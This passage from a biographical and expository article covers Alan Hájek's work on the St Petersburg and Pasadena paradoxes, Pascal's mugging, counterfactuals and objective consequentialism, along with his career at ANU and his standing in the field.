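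Daniel Bernoulli's eighteenth-century solution assumed that an extra dollar matters less to a richer person. He measured the value of money by its logarithm, which makes the game worth $4 to someone with no other money. Hájek answers that the payoffs can grow faster. If the game pays $4, $16, $256, $65,536 and so on, the logarithms double each time, and the expected value is infinite again.

A cap on utility would block every game of this kind, and the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Aumann both favoured one. Hájek accepts that real people probably have a saturation point, but he doesn't see why utility must have one in principle. It is easy to explain why probability has a maximum of 1, but nobody can say what the maximum utility is, and length and time have no maximum. A Caltech student once joked to Hájek that he hated his hometown so much that his utility was his distance from it.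 Hájek finds a cap even less attractive in ethics. If the payoffs are people with good lives, each new person should count as much as the last, which a cap would rule out.

Hájek himself accepts that the game has infinite value. Suppose the payoffs are in units of utility. A shortened game that ends with no prize if the first ten tosses are all tails is worth 10, one that allows eleven tosses is worth 11, and so on. The full game never pays less than a shortened one and sometimes pays more, so it is better than every finite amount.

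This argument won't persuade anyone who believes in a cap, because the shortened games would then stop gaining a full unit with each extra toss. It also resembles reasoning that Hájek has helped cast doubt on. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, which he wrote with Bartha and Barker, discusses a puzzle in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many slices. Each slice is worth eating, but if Eve eats infinitely many, she has to leave Eden. A series of sensible choices can thus lead to a terrible result. The St Petersburg argument may avoid this problem, since it only compares the full game with one shorter game at a time and doesn't require infinitely many choices.

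### The Pasadena and Altadena games

In 2004 Harris Nover and Hájek published *Vexing expectations*, which introduced a game with no expected value, finite or infinite. They called it the Pasadena game, after the city where Caltech is. It uses the same coin tosses, but if the first heads comes on toss n, the amount at stake is 2ⁿ/n dollars. The player wins that amount if n is odd and pays it if n is even. The possible results are a gain of $2, a loss of $2, a gain of $2.67, a loss of $4, a gain of $6.40 and so on.

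Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 and so on. The sum approaches about 0.69 when the terms are added in that order. Reordering them so that two losses follow each gain, as in 1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 and so on, halves the sum.

Reordering the terms can make the total approach any other figure too, because the gains alone add up to infinity and so do the losses. To reach 100, for example, one adds gains until the total passes 100, then losses until it falls below, then gains again, and so on. The terms shrink towards zero, so the total closes in on 100. The reordering changes only the order in which the payoffs are listed, not the game itself.

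Decision theory therefore can't determine how much to pay for the game, or even whether to play it in return for a million dollars. According to *AAPC Summary Part II* (2005), a report of a talk he gave on the paradox, Hájek distinguished undefined expressions, such as 1/0, which can have no value, from cases in which there is no fact of the matter.

An obvious reply is to add the terms in the order of the tosses. In *Putting Expectations in Order* (2007), Alan Baker argued that standard decision theory is rightly sensitive to order. But a machine could pick the number n in a single step, with the same probabilities and payoffs, without any tosses to order the terms. Someone who prefers the order of the tosses has to explain why the machine's gamble should be worth a different amount.

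The Altadena game adds a dollar to every result of the Pasadena game, so the possible results are a gain of $3, a loss of $1, a gain of $3.67, a loss of $3 and so on. It is plainly the better game, since it leaves the player a dollar better off however the coin lands. But it has no expected value either, so expected utility theory can't rank it higher. This problem is harder to dismiss than the theory's failure to set a price for the Pasadena game, because everyone knows which game is better.

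Mark Colyvan proposed comparing two games by subtracting one's payoff from the other's in each case, then averaging the differences. The Altadena game pays $1 more than the Pasadena game in every case, so the expected difference is $1 and Altadena is the better game. The method doesn't help in deciding whether to play the Pasadena game, because the expected difference between playing and not playing is the original series. It also fails if the two games use separate coins, because the difference is then not always $1 and has no expected value.

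Kenny Easwaran looked instead at what would happen over many plays. The average result per play of the Pasadena game will very probably be close to $0.69, and the probability rises with the number of plays. He called that figure the game's weak expectation. It is weak because the average never settles permanently, since a rare enormous gain or loss will always disturb it again. For the Altadena game the figure is $1.69, which gives the right ranking. Alexander (2011), in *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, used a modified Pasadena game to argue that a weak expectation can be a very poor guide to the value of a single play. That is a serious objection, because the original question was what one play is worth.

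Hájek and Nover preferred to look for new axioms, the basic rules about preferences from which decision theory derives expected utility. In *Perplexing expectations* (2006), they accepted that the existing axioms do not determine the value of the Pasadena game, and suggested that further axioms might. Terrence Fine then proved that the existing axioms permit any finite values for these games, even a higher value for Pasadena than for Altadena. In *Complex Expectations* (2008), Hájek and Nover took this as proof that the standard theory is inadequate.

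Bartha (2016), in *Making Do Without Expectations*, took up the same challenge. Colyvan and Hájek replied in *Making Ado Without Expectations*, which compares Colyvan's method with Bartha's relative utilities. They concluded that both make progress but neither solves every problem. The difficulty remains despite newer proposals. Wilkinson (2024), in *Flummoxing expectations*, shows that extensions of expected utility theory often fail to rank options even where the right ranking is obvious.

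### Improbable offers

Jeffrey said that anyone who offers the St Petersburg game is a liar, since nobody has an unlimited bank account. Hájek told 80,000 Hours that this reminded him of a story about the physicist Richard Feynman. Mathematicians have proved that, in theory, a solid ball can be divided into pieces and reassembled as two balls of the original size. Someone described this to Feynman using an orange, and he bet that it was false. When he heard how it worked, he protested that he had thought they meant a real orange. Hájek sympathises, but he still thinks something is wrong with a theory that gives absurd answers about a conceivable case.

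He also thinks that disbelief doesn't solve the problem. If a person has a credence of one in a trillion that the offer is genuine, its expected utility is still infinite, because one trillionth of infinity is infinity. Even without an offer, whatever they do now has infinite expected utility as long as they give some credence to playing the St Petersburg game one day. Similarly, when someone chooses between pizza and Chinese food, neither dinner has an expected utility if there is any chance that the evening will end with the Pasadena game.

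Only a credence of zero prevents this, and Hájek doubts that anyone's evidence is strong enough to justify one. He described the choice as a dilemma. Someone with a positive credence is practically irrational because they can no longer tell good options from bad, but assigning zero seems theoretically irrational because it means treating something conceivable as impossible.

By then the discussion included Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger makes an improbable offer of vast value. Hájek and Jackson retell Nick Bostrom's version. A mugger promises Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in return for his wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. Pascal's credence that the mugger will deliver is one in 10 quadrillion. The expected gain is 100 happy days, so he hands over the wallet. Every number here is finite, so ruling out infinite utilities would not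 change the result. Hájek and Jackson add that a random passer-by might also be able to deliver such a reward, in which case Pascal should perhaps offer his wallet without waiting for a mugger.

One remedy is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Nicholas Smith defended a version of this in 2014, and Hájek was among those who objected. One difficulty is that in a large enough lottery, each ticket's chance of winning falls below any threshold, yet one ticket has to win. Another is that tiny chances can be worth taking. In an example that Hájek and Jackson borrow from Patrick Kaczmarek, a warlord will release a medicine that could save millions of lives if she gets someone's wallet and it snows in Los Angeles next week. Handing over the wallet seems more reasonable here than in the mugging.

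The alternative is fanaticism, the view that any chance of a good, however small, can outweigh any certain benefit if the good is large enough. Hájek and Jackson consider the matter unresolved, since rejecting fanaticism may have even worse consequences than accepting it. They note that people have applied reasoning like Pascal's to subjects including nuclear policy, euthanasia and AI. One example they report, but do not endorse, is Derek Leben's argument that the chance of an infinite loss from AI outweighs its benefits.

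When 80,000 Hours asked how people should make everyday decisions, Hájek said that "for practical purposes, I think you have to be dogmatic" and give the strange cases a credence of zero. Another option, which he had heard from a statistician, is to leave them out of the model. He compared this to David Hume, who left his philosophical doubts behind when he went out into the world. But he thought Pascal's wager was harder to set aside, because many religious people do believe in an infinite reward.

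## The Australian National University, professional roles and counterfactuals, from 2004

Hájek had accepted a senior offer from ANU's Research School of Social Sciences by July 2004, according to the philosophy news blog Leiter Reports (*Philosopher Alan Hajek from Cal Tech to the ANU*, 2004). ANU had recently lost two well-known philosophers, Michael Smith and Philip Pettit, and it recruited David Chalmers in the same year as Hájek. AcademicJobs dates the start of Hájek's professorship to 2005. He later served as head of department. In a 2016 update for the University of Pittsburgh centre he had once visited, he wrote that he had "gladly returned fully to the life of the mind" the year before. ANU still lists him as a professor, and he belongs to its research centres for moral, social and political theory and for philosophy of the sciences. The Australian Academy of the Humanities elected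 him a Fellow in 2007, according to its *Find Fellows* page.

Many readers know Hájek from the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*. His entry on Pascal's wager dates from 1998 and his entry on interpretations of probability from 2002, and he was still revising them in 2022 and 2023. He also wrote the entry on infinity (2021) with Graham Oppy, Kenny Easwaran and Paolo Mancosu. These dates come from the bibliography on Philosophie.ch's *Alan Hájek (hajek-a)* page. He and Christopher Hitchcock edited *The Oxford Handbook of Probability and Philosophy* (2016), which opens with their introduction to the subject, "Probability for Everyone – Even Philosophers".

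Two books of his own have taken longer, and neither seems to have appeared by 2025. In 2007 he described *Arrows and Haloes: Probabilities, Conditionals, Desires, Beliefs*, for Oxford University Press, as his main project. It is missing from his 2016 and 2017 updates and from the Philosophie.ch bibliography, which runs to 2023. In 2022 80,000 Hours reported that he was working on a book about counterfactuals called *'Would' Work*. His 2025 article on counterfactuals cites an unpublished manuscript but no book.

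### Chance and "would"

A counterfactual is a conditional about what would have happened if something had been the case, such as "if I had released the cup, it would have fallen." Hájek thinks that most of the counterfactuals people utter are false. He argues that if there was any chance that the cup would not fall, then it might not have fallen, which contradicts the claim that it would have. Knowability's *Most Counterfactuals are False* (2007), a blog post named after his paper, summarised this argument in August 2007.

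The first example in Hájek's *Most Counterfactuals are False* is a coin that nobody tosses. He borrows a story from Stalnaker in which Tweedledee is sure of heads and Tweedledum of tails. If a thief runs off with the coin after the toss, one of them is right, though they will never learn which. If the thief takes it before the toss, Stalnaker sees little reason to say that either is right. Hájek goes further and says both are wrong, because if some fact settled how the coin would have landed, the toss would not have been a matter of chance.

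Even if the coin were so biased that tails had a one-in-a-million chance, Hájek thinks it would be false that the coin would have landed heads if someone had tossed it. Quantum mechanics seems to imply that there are small chances like this almost everywhere. A cue ball has a minute chance of tunnelling through the 8 ball, so it is false that if the cue ball hit the 8 ball, the 8 ball would start rolling. Determinism would not make ordinary counterfactuals true either. In a deterministic world, the result of a toss depends on exactly how someone tosses the coin, and "if someone had tossed it" doesn't specify this.

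In *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals* (2025), Hájek turned this idea into a truth condition. The counterfactual "if A were true, C would be true" holds exactly when chₜ(C|A) = 1, where chₜ gives the chances at a time t shortly before the time that A concerns. If t is too early, it allows needless changes to history, but it must be early enough for A to come about naturally. People who imagine Richard Nixon pressing the nuclear button, for example, picture him walking up to it, not lunging at it in the last second. Hájek accepts that this leaves t somewhat vague.

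On this view, plain "would" means "would certainly", but weaker claims can still be true. For example, it is true that if someone had tossed a fair coin, it is 50% probable that it would have landed heads, because the conditional chance was 1/2.

A lottery example shows why Hájek doesn't think a very high chance is enough to make a "would" claim true. Suppose a lottery would have had a million tickets and exactly one winner, but nobody ever held it. Each ticket would have had a 99.9999% chance of losing. If a chance of 99.9% were enough for "would", it would be true that ticket 1 would have lost, that ticket 2 would have lost, and so on. Together, these claims imply that every ticket would have lost, which contradicts the assumption that one would have won. The same problem arises for any threshold below 100% if the lottery is large enough.

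Hájek imagines tossing a coin 100 million times, with a one-in-a-million chance of tails on each toss. If a counterfactual were true whenever its probability passed some threshold, it would be true that each toss would land heads, and so that all of them would. Yet the expected number of tails is 100, and the chance of getting none is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

Both examples use agglomeration, the rule that if C would be the case given A, and D would be the case given A, then both would be. Someone could keep the threshold and reject the rule. Many philosophers take a similar position on belief, since a person can reasonably believe of each lottery ticket that it will lose without believing that all of them will. This position is harder to accept for "would", because counterfactuals are about what would happen rather than how confident anyone is.

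Even a chance of 1 is not quite certainty, which causes a related problem for Hájek. Suppose a radioactive atom didn't decay last year. If it had decayed, it would have decayed at some instant. But the chance of its decaying at any exact instant was zero, so the chance of its not decaying at that instant was 1. Read literally, his condition implies, for every instant, that the atom would not have decayed then. In a footnote, he suggests using infinitesimal probabilities, or ranking chances without numbers and requiring the highest rank. The ranking fits better with his earlier complaint that nobody can say which infinitesimal to use.

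Hájek is happy for people to keep saying that the cup would have fallen. Its chance of falling was so close to 1 that the sentence is approximately true, and he compares it to "France is hexagonal", which is false but good enough for most conversations. In the lottery, "ticket 1 would have lost" is also approximately true, but small errors add up, and "every ticket would have lost" is far from true. Sometimes people need to be precise, and someone who knows that 98 people came to a party shouldn't say that exactly 100 did.

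### The most similar worlds

Most philosophers prefer an account of counterfactuals that Stalnaker proposed in 1968 and Lewis revised in 1973. On this account, "if A were the case, C would be the case" is true if C is true in the worlds most similar to the actual world among the possible worlds where A is true. Stalnaker assumed that there is always a single most similar world, but Lewis objected that there can be ties. If the composers Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, both might have been French or both Italian, and neither possibility seems more similar to the actual world.

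Lewis also thought that there may be no closest world. If he had been over 7 feet tall, a height of 7 feet and half an inch would have been closer to his actual height than 7 feet and one inch, 7 feet and a third of an inch would have been closer still, and so on. Hájek uses this example against him. If closer heights make worlds more similar, then had Lewis been over 7 feet tall, he would have been less than an inch over, less than half an inch over, and so on without end. Together, these claims leave no height he could have had. A defender of Lewis can reply that agglomeration applies only to finitely many claims. But even the individual claims are odd, because nobody thinks that if Lewis had been over 7 feet tall, he would have been within a thousandth of an inch of it.

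Hájek's general complaint is that looking only at the most similar worlds ignores real possibilities slightly further away, and so gives answers that are too specific.

Chance causes another problem. Lewis said that remarkable coincidences, such as a very long run of heads, are "quasi-miracles" that make a world less similar to the actual one. Suppose 20 heads in a row would be a quasi-miracle. Then his account implies that if an untossed coin had landed heads on its first 19 tosses, it would not have landed heads on the 20th, which is the gambler's fallacy again.

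J. Robert G. Williams replaced quasi-miracles with atypical outcomes, meaning ones that are not mathematically random. Hájek answers by dividing the universe into a huge number of small regions. On Williams's account, for each region, if Hájek had blinked at a certain moment, nothing atypical would have happened there. By agglomeration, if he had blinked, nothing atypical would have happened anywhere. But in a large universe, it would be astonishing if nothing atypical ever happened.

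His own account has a surprising result too. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and it lands heads. On Stalnaker's and Lewis's accounts, this implies that if someone tossed the coin, it would land heads, because no world is more similar to the actual world than the actual world itself. On Hájek's account that counterfactual is false, because the chance of heads before the toss was only 1/2.

### Replies to the scepticism

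Hannes Leitgeb (2012) also uses conditional chances, but requires them only to be very high, and context determines how high. In most conversations it is then true that the cup would have fallen. The lottery is less of a problem if the threshold can rise when people discuss all the tickets together, so that "ticket 1 would have lost" stops being true. The drawback is that the truth of a claim about one ticket depends on what else people are discussing.

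Hájek (2014) criticised Leitgeb's and Edgington's probability-based accounts. By 2025 he regarded their differences as minor compared with their shared disagreement with Lewis. He also accepted that an account like Leitgeb's can keep many of his own account's advantages without making most counterfactuals false.

Contextualists say that the conversation determines which possibilities count. If nobody is thinking about freak updrafts, a world in which one catches the cup is irrelevant, so it is true that the cup would have fallen. Hájek answers that chance "persists heedless of your ignorance". A contextualist can accept this and still call the counterfactual true. Similarly, the beer in the shop doesn't refute someone who says "there's no beer" while looking in the fridge, because the sentence was only about the fridge. Hájek's case is stronger when people are trying to understand the universe,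 since a physicist or a philosopher studying causation has no excuse for ignoring small chances. But that supports scepticism about counterfactuals in physics and philosophy more than in everyday conversation.

Stefánsson (2017), in *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics*, proposes that there are basic facts about what would have happened, which he calls counterfacts. On this view, there is a fact about whether an untossed coin would have landed heads or tails, even though nobody can observe it. The proposal has some appeal because people accept that "the coin will land heads" can be true before a toss. Hájek replies that the toss eventually settles a prediction, whereas nothing ever settles what an untossed coin would have done. He also objects to the number of counterfacts, since there would have to be a complete history for every way things might have been, and further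 facts about how those histories could have been different. But people who find this extravagant may find it just as hard to believe that most everyday counterfactuals are false.

### Objective consequentialism

Objective consequentialism holds that the right act is the one with the best consequences, perhaps counted until the end of history. In *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals* (2024), Hájek imagines someone who helps an old lady across the street instead of going to the pub. The trip to the pub never happened, so it has no consequences. To compare the two acts, a consequentialist has to consider the consequences it would have had.

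A small change to one evening can affect who is born, by slightly delaying a conception so that a different sperm reaches the egg. The resulting person then has different descendants. Some of the possible histories contain latter-day Buddhas and others latter-day Hitlers. Hájek thinks that if conception is a matter of chance, any claim that a particular one of these histories would have followed is false.

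Determinism seems more promising for the consequentialist, but it leads to a dilemma. A person can choose to go to the pub, but "going to the pub" is too vague to have one definite history, because arriving a millisecond later might change who is born. "Arriving 17 milliseconds after 6:03 and 24 seconds, and moving one's hands in exactly this way" is a better candidate, but nobody can choose to arrive at 17 milliseconds rather than 18.

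Hájek calls this inability clumsiness. It differs from cluelessness, the familiar objection that nobody knows the long-term effects of their acts. If God told someone that arriving at 17 milliseconds would lead to Buddhas and arriving at 18 would lead to Hitlers, they would no longer be clueless, but they still couldn't use the information. A person may be able to choose the second in which they arrive, but arrivals within that second could still lead to very different histories.

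Deterministic laws determine a single future only given the state of the whole world, and even an exact description of one person's evening covers only a tiny part of it. As Hájek puts it, "all we have is a selfie". One reply is to keep everything else as it actually was, but under determinism a different evening requires either a break in the laws of nature or a different past. Hájek doubts that there is a fact about exactly which change there would have been.

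The obvious solution, which Hájek himself recommends, is to use expected consequences. An act's value is then its expected value, calculated from the chances of its possible consequences given the act. These chances exist even if nobody performs the act. Suppose a psychopath connects a doomsday device to a fair coin, so that heads would kill billions of people. It isn't true that billions would die, so a theory based only on what would happen cannot count their deaths against the psychopath. It can count the risk as a harm, but that leaves out the deaths themselves. The expected-value version counts half of the full loss.

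Chances are also less sensitive to small details. Arriving a millisecond later may change who is born, but it hardly affects the chance of another Hitler. Hájek compares this to a Galton board, on which balls fall through rows of pegs and pile up at the bottom. Nobody can predict the path of one ball, but moving the release point to the left moves the whole pile to the left. Similarly, nobody knows everything that will follow from a donation to Oxfam, but its possible consequences are better on average than those of a killing spree.

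That pair of acts is an easy case. It is much less clear whether helping the old lady improves the distant future more than going to the pub does, and Hájek admits that many cases are harder. Hilary Greaves had argued that people can be clueless even about which act has the higher expected value. He answers that if someone's credences are too imprecise to rank two acts, they have nothing to be clueless about, because neither act is better by their own lights, but this doesn't tell them what to do.

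The proposal also works only if the expected values exist. Hájek says in passing that the sums are plausibly finite for people like us. This is in tension with his earlier argument that any positive credence in playing the St Petersburg game makes every option's expected utility infinite.

Frank Jackson had proposed a probabilistic version of consequentialism in 1991, so the objection applies to one common formulation, not the whole theory. Most other moral theories also give consequences some weight, and Hájek argues that they face the same problem whenever they appeal to what would happen in the long term.

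### Standing in the field

Several universities have organised events around Hájek's work. In June 2015 he gave three talks on counterfactuals at a two-day meeting in Belgrade, where other philosophers commented on his work on conditionals, according to the University of Belgrade's *Workshop with Alan Hájek* page. Trnava University in Slovakia held "A Week With Alan Hájek", with seven lectures, one of them televised. His earlier keynotes included talks at the first *Synthese* conference, in Copenhagen, and at a conference on modality and science in Boulder, Colorado.

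According to the Harvard Philosophy Department's *Colloquium Lecture* notice, he presented his argument about consequentialism at Harvard in April 2025. On 28 October 2025 he gave a keynote, "A Chancy Theory of Counterfactuals", at a conference of the International Academy for the Philosophy of the Sciences in Hangzhou, China. The ANU School of Philosophy's *Alan Hajek delivers keynote at AIPS 2025 in Hangzhou* (2025) reports that he proposed his chance-based account as a new paradigm for philosophy, linguistics, AI and other fields.

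Citations and replies are better evidence of Hájek's influence than invitations. PhilArchive counts 329 citations of *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*. His claim that most counterfactuals are false prompted detailed replies while it was still in an unpublished draft. Leitgeb used his own theory to assess the claim, and Stefánsson developed counterfacts to avoid it. Alexander Kocurek published "Does Chance Undermine Would?" in *Mind* in 2022, and Schwarz discussed it on his blog. Schwarz has also written a chapter for *Could, Would, Should: Essays in Honour of Alan Hájek*, edited by Branden Fitelson and Jeremiah Joven Joaquin.
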